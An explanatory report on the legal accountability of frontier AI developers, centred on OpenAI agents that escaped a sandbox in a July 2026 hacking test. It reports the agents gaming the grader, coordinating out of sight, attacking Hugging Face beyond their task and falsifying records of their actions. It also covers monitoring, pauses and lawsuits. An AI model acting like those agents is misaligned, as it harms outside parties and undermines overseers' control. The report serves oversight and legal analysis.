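# Accountability for AI developers who keep scaling systems after their risks are documented

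## What has been documented, and three ways to respond

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX are the main American examples. These companies or their leaders have said publicly that such systems could cause serious harm, and they have kept building stronger ones. Courts and legislatures began only in 2026 to consider seriously whether that conduct is a wrong, who should answer for it and what the consequences should be. Most of the cases are undecided, so the public record consists largely of allegations and company statements, with a small amount of outside investigation.

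Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power, data and training, including training before any release. Much of this training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Many of the tasks require agents, which are AI systems that run code and use other software over many steps with little supervision. Because agents act on real computers even during training, developers confine them to a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no route to other systems or the internet.

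OpenAI has given several reasons why an unreleased model may not be safer than a released one, even though customers cannot reach it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on a later OpenAI document, adds that research set-ups can be larger than anything the public uses (OpenAI once put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem) and that training involves masses of actions that no person reviews individually. Testers also deliberately switch off protections to find out the worst a model can do.

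OpenAI's written rules only partly covered this. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous capability, regardless of plans for release. At the lower "High" level, it requires them for deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law, applies to released models and only in some cases to models used internally. A model could therefore be dangerous during training, before most of the formal checks applied.

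### Incidents

A documented risk is a danger supported by evidence available to the developer. That evidence varies widely in strength, and the strongest concerns events that have already happened.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concedes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models were running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test when they bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised both Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The agents also hacked four other services, which Fortune could not name in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

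OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the logs: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of test tasks in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a string of data as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, found traces of other agents that the system should have hidden from them, and set up a message board. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

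Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. But they wrongly reasoned that the grader would read their logs and reject a proof obtained that way, so hundreds of them started projects to fool the grader. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. About 700 agents took part from 11 July, some after noting in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. It also found that agents had falsified some record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

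According to OpenAI's own report, as summarised by 日本時事新聞, an internal software service that its agents were misusing became unstable and went down on 4 July, and staff began handling the matter as a security incident the next day. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

METR acknowledged several limits to its findings. OpenAI fixed the dates and the seven questions. The earlier incidents, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned repairs were out of scope. The researchers spent six days on site, relied heavily on AI agents that they called "often-unreliable" to read the logs, and gave OpenAI the power to redact non-public information. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. METR wrote that the report notes any redaction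 important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that a wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls in the drafting. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong, were harsher. They complained of a tiny team with no access to the main model involved, and one objected to calling the report "independent". Still, the researchers had some 1,300 transcripts of single agent runs, including the agents' reasoning, so the report is good evidence of what happened in that one week, though it provides little evidence of how often such things happen.

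The sources are weaker on frequency. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, the state says that the company recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not stop it in time. The claim is the state's account of what OpenAI admitted, and no court has ruled on it. The count also does not show how serious the events were.

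Other reports make a number that size believable. OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of further incidents, Kahn writes, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and leaks of ChatGPT users' private images. The Chinese news brief *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, from 华尔街见闻, reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic has also reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

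### Test results

Developers also publish results from testing their own models. They have a stake in these results, so the unfavourable ones are more persuasive. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. It then wrote new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The improvement is real, but the replay covered only a small set of failures that OpenAI already knew about.

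In August the company disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattack capability. In October it had its strongest models attack its rebuilt training environment, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. A company that finds such weaknesses before an incident is acting as it should, and it also creates a dated record of what it knew.

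In August 2026, Anthropic pointed to its own 186-page risk report and said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A fair account of whether developers ignore risk has to include such assessments, but this conclusion came from the company that a pause would have hurt.

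### Warnings and forecasts

The executives' statements are better known than the test results, but they are weaker evidence. They show that the speakers had the danger in mind, but not that any particular model was dangerous. Many are collected in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofit groups brought against the five American developers in November 2026. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25% in 2025. Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper listed permanent destruction of humanity among the possible harms. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was milder, listing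 misuse in cyberattacks and biology and the need to keep humanity in control. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these quotations, and the oldest date from before OpenAI existed.

A statement in Anthropic's share prospectus carries more weight, because a company that misleads investors in such a document can be liable to them. Before selling shares to the public, an American company files a registration statement that lists the risks to its business. According to Platkin LLP, Anthropic warned in the version it amended on 10 November 2026 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. A risk of harm that neither the firm nor its insurers could pay for is usually called an uninsurable risk. Lawyers draft these lists to be inclusive, and the passage describes the size of a possible loss without giving a probability, but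 it is a formal statement that the company made while it was still scaling.

Amodei's 25% is a forecast, and such forecasts remain in dispute. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. There is no series of comparable past events to check such figures against.

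People draw different predictions even from the July attack. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and perhaps the last. Some LessWrong commenters blamed the test. They cited an estimate that 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs could not be broken in the intended way, and argued that this left agents already instructed to hack with nothing to try but cheating. California's lawyers dismiss the talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and describe a foreseeable failure to secure and supervise an experiment. If poor test design and security explain the attack, fixing both would remove much of the danger, but if it came from a tendency that grows with capability, that tendency would remain after the fixes. The evidence so far does not settle which explanation is right, though a claim that OpenAI was careless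 in July can succeed under either.

### What the developers did next

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI explained that it did so because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company also tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring, which it estimates uses about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

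On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but two and a half hours went by before the work stopped, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn inferred that the August measures had been insufficient, and noted that an outside research firm, Transluce AI, had found signs of a possible attempt by an OpenAI agent to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend. OpenAI had not answered questions about that.

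During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument from evidence that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but described full safety cases as something it was still working towards. It resumed training three days later. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the 23 October announcement.

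OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November sets out the rules now in force. They divide a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and require a safety review before each move to the next stage. Frontier models are trained without an internet connection. A central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. According to a summary by 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also conceded that it cannot yet trust a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm at the research stage, so it relies on containment.

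Anthropic, which had earlier in the year withdrawn its commitment to pause unilaterally, did not follow. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies released some models to selected partners first and signed a joint letter on pacing development, but "neither is stopping," Axios wrote. The main dispute is whether the companies' costly precautions make it acceptable for them to continue.

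### Kinds of legal proceeding

A record like this can lead to civil, criminal or regulatory proceedings. In a civil case, an injured party, or sometimes a government, sues and usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. The court can then order payment or issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring a fine or prison. In a regulatory proceeding, an agency enforces rules written for an industry and can fine or restrict a company, though a court can generally review its decision. California's suit against OpenAI is civil, although a state brought it and seeks penalties.

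Civil claims for harm can rest on negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company must pay for harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence, though the industry has hardly settled what counts as reasonable care. Responsibility may also be shared among the model's maker, the company that hosts it, the business that adapts it and the user who gives it a task.

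### Sanction, compensation and wind-down

People who say a developer should be "held accountable" can mean different things. A sanction, such as a fine or a criminal sentence, is a burden imposed because conduct was wrong. Compensation makes up for a loss, whether or not anyone is punished. A wind-down ends an activity, a product or a company in an orderly way and provides for those who depend on it or were harmed by it.

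Suppose a firm that stores gas in a tank beside a village switches off the leak alarm to save money, knowing the danger. An inspector finds out and has the alarm working again within the hour. No gas has escaped, so there is no harm to compensate, and the tank is as safe as before, so there is no reason to close it. A fine is still fitting, because the firm put other people at risk.

Suppose instead that the firm has done everything properly, but a valve with a flaw that no inspection could have revealed leaks gas and ruins a farmer's greenhouse. The firm replaces the valve. It doesn't deserve punishment and can safely keep operating, but there is a good case that it should pay for the greenhouse, since it, not the farmer, profits from the tank.

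Now suppose there has been no leak or carelessness, but a new survey shows that the ground under the tank is sinking, and no repair will hold. The firm owes nobody a fine or damages, but it should empty the tank and close the site over some months, and help the households that heat with its gas find another supply.

The July attack raises all these issues, and again they can have different answers. Hugging Face's costs are a matter for compensation. If OpenAI's staff understood what the breakdown of 4 July meant and started the next test anyway, that decision could merit a sanction even if Hugging Face had lost nothing. Whether OpenAI should train still stronger models depends on whether its containment will hold, which neither a fine nor a payment to Hugging Face would establish. Compensation also works only if someone can pay, and Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that in the worst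 case perhaps no insurer could.

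## When a developer counts as knowing about a risk

A company's liability for an accident often depends on what it knew beforehand. It may owe nothing if it could not have foreseen the harm, but it will usually owe compensation if it should have. If it saw the danger and went ahead anyway, a court may punish it as well. Frontier developers keep unusually full records of their own tests and incidents, so any case against them is likely to depend on what can be proved from those records.

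### Grades of knowledge

A company has actual knowledge of a fact when someone whose knowledge counts as the company's knows it. Once OpenAI's staff discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July 2026, OpenAI had actual knowledge that its agents could break out of a test and into another company's systems.

The law treats a firm as knowing what a reasonable firm in its position would have found out, which is called constructive knowledge. The weeks before 20 July may be an example. A claimant could argue that the internal breakdown of 4 July should have shown OpenAI what its agents were capable of before it started the hacking test. OpenAI could reply that the breakdown gave little sign of an attack on an outside company, and the public record does not settle the point. Constructive knowledge can be enough to breach a duty of care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*,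 the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches that duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

Courts generally treat wilful blindness as equivalent to actual knowledge. Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting a fact and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The US Supreme Court set out both elements in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which the defendant had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. An AI equivalent would be a manager who hears from two engineers that an agent is probably reading customers' private files, then cancels the audit that would show whether it is and tells the team to stop keeping logs.

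Recklessness is going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk, even without being certain that anyone will be hurt. Suppose tests show that a model sometimes escapes its sandbox. A research director reads the results but starts a larger run with internet access before anyone has fixed the weakness, because a launch date is close. The director has been reckless, even if they hope that nothing will happen and turn out to be right.

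Unlike the other forms of knowledge, constructive knowledge does not depend on anyone at the company having been aware of the risk. A claimant can prove it by showing what competent firms in the industry do. Proving that someone suspected a danger or chose to run a risk usually requires messages, minutes or witnesses from inside the company.

### How specific the knowledge must be

A developer might know that models of this kind can misbehave, that this particular model does, or that a particular harm is likely. Every frontier developer knows the first, and several have said so in published work. If that knowledge were enough for recklessness, every developer in the industry would be reckless, whatever precautions it took.

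Negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Requiring knowledge of the particular harm would be too demanding, since nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face to learn how a grader worked. But an intrusion into someone else's computers is a foreseeable result of giving thousands of agents a hacking test in a sandbox that might not contain them.

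The most useful evidence is therefore about a kind of failure, in the same model or a closely related one, under similar conditions. This is harder to apply to scaling than to a drug or a car, because the developer decides to train a stronger model before anyone can test it. The developer has to reason from the previous model's results, which might not carry over, since new training can remove an old fault or introduce a new one. Still, a developer that has seen one model escape, and expects the next to be better at hacking, has a specific reason to check its containment first. OpenAI acknowledged this when it explained its first pause in training.

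### Whose knowledge counts

American courts usually treat a company as knowing whatever an employee learns about matters within that employee's job. If an engineer whose job is to monitor test runs sees an agent leave its sandbox, the company counts as knowing, even if the engineer tells nobody.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a bank that had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The court approved an instruction that let jurors add together what different employees knew. It reasoned that large companies divide up their work and should not escape liability because their knowledge is divided too.

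Suppose one engineer at a developer notices agents exchanging messages that the system should block. Another knows that a recent check of the sandbox failed. A manager approves the next run without having heard about either problem. Under the 1987 approach, the company knew both facts, and a jury could easily call the approval careless. Calling it reckless is much harder, because no one person understood the risk and decided to take it. Many later courts have refused to find intent by combining what different people knew.

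California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has a stricter rule for punitive damages, which are money awarded beyond the claimant's loss to punish and deter. A company pays them only if an officer, director or managing agent (roughly, someone with real authority over company policy) took part in the wrongdoing or knowingly approved it. An award can therefore depend on whether a warning reached the top of the company. The rule protects a company from punishment for what a junior employee did, but it also gives senior people a reason not to want to hear bad news.

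Courts developed these rules for human employees, and it is unclear how they apply to software that monitors other software. In September a person at OpenAI looked at the automatic alert about the breach within minutes. If nobody had opened it for a week, it would be odd to say that anyone at OpenAI was aware of the breach. OpenAI would seem to have had constructive knowledge instead, since a reasonable company reads its own alerts.

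### Executives' estimates of disaster

Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly could be an admission in a technical sense, because American courts generally let a claimant use a company leader's statements against the company. A jury might therefore hear the estimate, but that doesn't settle what it proves.

The number is a forecast, and because no agreed method lies behind it, it is also an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a company filing is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. An executive who privately thought disaster likely and told the public that it was very unlikely could be liable for the deception, but Amodei did roughly the opposite.

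The estimate would still help a claimant. It would make it difficult for Anthropic to argue that catastrophe had never occurred to its leaders, and if Amodei meant it literally, the risk was plainly serious. But the figure is about AI in general, not any one company's next training run. It does not show how much of the danger Anthropic adds or whether the company had a good reason to continue, so it cannot establish recklessness by itself. A claimant's lawyer should prefer a less dramatic statement that admits a fact about a particular system, such as an executive writing that the model now in training escaped in three of its last hundred tests and that the repair failed.

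### The social media verdicts and settlement

No court has yet decided what a frontier developer knew about loss of control. The closest recent cases concern social media. American law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. The claimants therefore focused on the companies' own designs and statements, and internal research is good evidence about both.

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state alleged that Meta had presented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees and outside experts. On 24 March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), this was the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000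 violations. The number of violations reflects how many children the deception reached, whether or not they came to harm. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been.

Education Week (2026) reported that jurors found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. New Mexico's highest court held in 1991 that a company makes a misleading statement knowingly if reasonable diligence would have revealed the truth, so "knowingly" here includes constructive knowledge. But the statute allows penalties only for wilful violations, so the size of the award implies something worse than a failure to check.

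After a second, non-jury phase of the trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that the platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to change its products. In his written findings, he quoted Meta's internal documents at length. According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. According to a 2019 document, 26% of the people whom Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. An employee wrote in a 2020 chat that a single feature, which suggests people the user may know, accounted for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules. One employee's remark is weaker evidence than the research. Still, the documents together concern measured problems in Meta's own products, which is far more specific than a general worry about social media. Meta said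 it would appeal.

In the California case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent on 25 March and awarded the plaintiff, a young woman known in court as K.G.M., $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Google responded that YouTube was a "responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). K.G.M.'s lawyers, The Lanier Law Firm, say in *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict* that the jurors found malice, oppression and fraud.

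In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the winning side, quotes her as finding substantial evidence of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of young users. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026), a neutral summary, also reports that she found ample support for the punitive award. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the jury had enough evidence for its verdict, so Kuhl did not have to decide for herself what Meta's managers were thinking. Both companies planned to appeal.

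On 26 August, eight days into a federal trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. According to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), the settled claims included allegations that Meta had knowingly exposed young users to serious mental harm and intentionally misled the public. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years by the states' count, or $18 billion by its own. It admitted no wrongdoing, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), and Instagram's head had denied hiding safety information when he testified the day before the settlement. The settlement, which needed a court's approval, therefore doesn't establish what Meta knew.

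A separate New Mexico lawsuit, about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, led to a much larger payment order. In September a jury found that Meta had wilfully misled users 43.9 million times, Hendricks reported in *Potential $219 billion penalty* (2026). The following month a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

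These cases are a good guide to lawsuits over chatbots that harm their users, but a weaker one to scaling. Meta had years of data on products that millions of children were already using, whereas much of the evidence about loss of control comes from tests of unreleased models, and the worst harms that developers warn about have not happened.

### The October 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026), and Texas followed by the end of October (IBTimes UK, *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*, 2026).

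Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding delusions. The states argue that OpenAI kept up a façade of safety with its nonprofit origins, its age ratings and a pledge of more computing power for safety research, which they say it did not fulfil. To show that OpenAI knew its claims were unfounded, they cite whistleblowers and other internal critics, who they say warned of dangers while the company rushed out one release after another with too little testing.

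The suits also cover rogue agents, citing OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Idaho's complaint goes furthest, blaming OpenAI's reckless behaviour for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", as reported in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also ask for limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models' aims match human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

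These are all allegations. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that a review of its misaligned models had found nothing close to the July attack. Fortune noted that every incident in the complaints might predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that this version is much safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media says that some of its protections don't work as intended.

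The states may not have to prove that OpenAI knew its assurances were false. Idaho's consumer protection law, for example, also covers a company that should have known with due care that it was misleading people. But the states do have to identify assurances that misled people. OpenAI will presumably point to the unfavourable test results it published. A broken promise about future research spending also differs from a false statement about a current product.

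Deception claims depend on the gap between what a company knew and what it told people. A developer that publishes its worst findings narrows that gap, so it is less exposed to these claims. But the same findings would help a claimant argue that the developer was reckless to keep scaling its systems.

### Whether liability discourages testing

Meta's own studies helped its opponents win, and lawyers at other companies will have noticed. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that studies a danger creates evidence that its product can cause harm and that it knew this, which exposes it to punitive damages. Most of Ramakrishnan's article, however, defends negligence law as a way to govern AI.

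Toxic chemicals and other dangerous products raise similar worries, but regulators of chemicals, cars and consumer goods can demand tests or disclosures. AI developers face much weaker rules. Society also depends on them unusually heavily, because most of the expertise is inside the companies and some of the worst risks are poorly understood.

Two hypothetical firms, Alder and Birch, train similar agents. Alder tests its agent, finds that it sometimes breaks into outside systems, records this in a memo, adds safeguards and carries on. Birch never tests its agent. Later, each firm's agent breaks into a different hospital's records and does $10 million of damage. Both hospitals sue. The memo shows that Alder knew about the risk, and an angry jury adds $30 million in punitive damages to the $10 million. Birch pays only the $10 million, because the hospital suing it can show only that a reasonable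 firm would have tested.

Birch's choice not to test may not be the cheaper one. Suppose the chance of such an attack without testing is 10%, which makes Birch's expected bill $1 million. If testing lets Alder cut the chance to 2%, its expected bill is 2% of $40 million, or $800,000, so testing has paid for itself even if Alder loses every case. If Alder can cut the chance only to 5%, its expected bill is $2 million, and not testing is cheaper. The objection is therefore strongest for dangers that a developer can find but cannot yet fix, which may include several of the worst AI risks.

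Alder's testing can also help its defence. A jury that thought its safeguards reasonable might award nothing. OpenAI has used this defence in a suit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The family alleges that the company rushed a model to market over the objections of safety staff. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that the model had passed, which a developer that never tested could not argue.

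One way to remove Birch's advantage is to treat the failure to test as a fault in itself. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone and has failed either to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident or to hire independent investigators. If Birch had to pay an extra $30 million, its expected bill would rise to $4 million, and Alder would do better in both versions of the example. Ramakrishnan also proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, such as by encouraging a user's suicide, a jury should be free to find the developer negligent without further proof, which would make Birch's empty files much less useful to it.

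The hospital may still have to show that a test would have prevented the attack, which is difficult when nobody ran one. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, considers this a serious weakness of negligence law. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when a defendant's carelessness made that type of accident more likely. Victims may also never find out whose agent attacked them. If Birch keeps so few logs that victims can trace only one attack in four, its expected bill falls from $4 million back to $1 million.

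Mandatory testing and incident reporting deal with both problems better, because they apply before anyone sues. If the law makes both firms run the same tests, Birch can no longer gain by avoiding them. California and New York already require frontier developers to have safety protocols against models that act on their own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. California's law, as enacted in 2025, also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate provision covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could fall outside both provisions.

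Lawmakers could also limit how developers' disclosures can be used against them. American aviation has long done this in part. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules can avoid a penalty, and federal law keeps the official accident board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Such protection encourages candour but can make it harder for injured people to prove their claims. New Mexico would have had a much weaker case against Meta if the law had shielded the company's internal research. A reasonable compromise would protect the report that a developer files with a regulator, leave the underlying logs and messages available to claimants, and give no protection to a company that told the public something different from what it reported.

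Employees need protection too, since a company can comply with a reporting law only if the people who file the reports hear about problems. California's 2025 law protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The October lawsuits relied on whistleblowers, which suggests how important such people are.

Ramakrishnan concludes that changes to liability alone will not fix the incentives, and that independent parties must have legal power to check whether developers are investigating properly. This seems right, although the checkers may not be very independent. Many of the leading outside evaluators used to work at the companies they assess, some probably still own shares in them, and they rely on the companies' goodwill for access. This concern is practical, since METR admits that a wish not to deter companies affected its drafting. *Attorney General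 Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a different model, in which an independent auditor has broad access to Meta's information and can take concerns directly to the states, so it does not need the company's permission to report what it finds.

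## When continuing after a warning is a legal wrong

A company that knows about a danger is liable only if it also broke a duty it owed to someone. Its duties depend on what it does after the warning, which might be keeping a product on sale, releasing a successor, using a model internally, training a stronger one, or raising money for the next round of development.

### Duties at each stage

A company that keeps selling a product after learning of a danger usually has to warn its users, and it may have to repair or withdraw the product if a reasonable company would. How much an AI developer can do depends on how it released the model. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer running a model on its own servers can watch for problems, retrain the model and suspend users. A developer that has published the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can do none of this for downloaded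 copies, so it has more reason to be careful before publication.

Before releasing a successor, a developer must take reasonable care to test it and fit safeguards, using what it learned from the previous model. The developer can also limit access at first, for example to organisations that run critical infrastructure, so that they can use the new model to find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers have the same tool. If courts decide that AI models are products, the rules on defective products will also apply.

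Those rules would not cover a model that the company uses only internally, because it has not sold or distributed the model. This gap matters because developers use their strongest models internally to speed up AI research, often with access that no customer's copy would have. Negligence law does cover internal use, and Ramakrishnan considers it the only part of tort law, the law of wrongful injuries, that clearly applies to AI developers today.

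The duty of care also covers training. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagined a company whose researchers test an unreleased model's abilities by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. They thought the company would plausibly be liable under existing law. The attack on Hugging Face two years later did far less damage but began in much the same way. Still, the developer's duty at this stage is to train carefully, and tort law imposes no general duty to refrain from training a stronger model. Regulation may not impose one either, since the EU's AI Act, for example, has an exemption for research.

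Raising money does not injure bystanders, so the duties that come with it are owed mostly to investors, whom the company must not mislead. A company could comply with securities law by telling investors frankly that its technology might cause an uninsurable disaster. That disclosure would not reduce the care the company owes to people outside it, who never agreed to bear the risk.

A warning can therefore require action at one stage but not at another. A developer that learns its chatbot flatters users in distress has a strong reason to change the product on sale but little reason to stop a training run on isolated computers. If it learns that its agents escape from sandboxes, the training run is the urgent problem, and a chatbot that can only write text may be safe to leave unchanged.

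### Negligence and the Hand formula

The best-known account of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard depended on the burden of doing so (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner was careless if B was less than P × L. Lawyers now usually apply the test to one precaution at a time, so a company must take a precaution if the burden is less than the loss multiplied by the reduction in the probability of an accident.

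Suppose a developer's work has a 2% chance each year of causing other people a $10 billion loss. Better containment would cost $50 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. It would save an expected $100 million a year, more than it costs, so leaving it out is negligent. If it cut the chance only to 1.7%, it would save an expected $30 million, and the developer could lawfully do without it. The dividing line is a cut of half a percentage point, where the expected savings equal the cost.

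Nobody can measure the yearly risk of an AI disaster precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 2%. A firm with a 2% yearly risk has about a two-in-three chance of going twenty years without a disaster, and a firm with a 1% risk has about a four-in-five chance. Twenty years without a disaster would barely help to tell the two firms apart, and frontier models change too quickly to provide even two comparable years. Each side in a lawsuit could find a qualified expert whose estimate supported its position on whether the precaution was justified.

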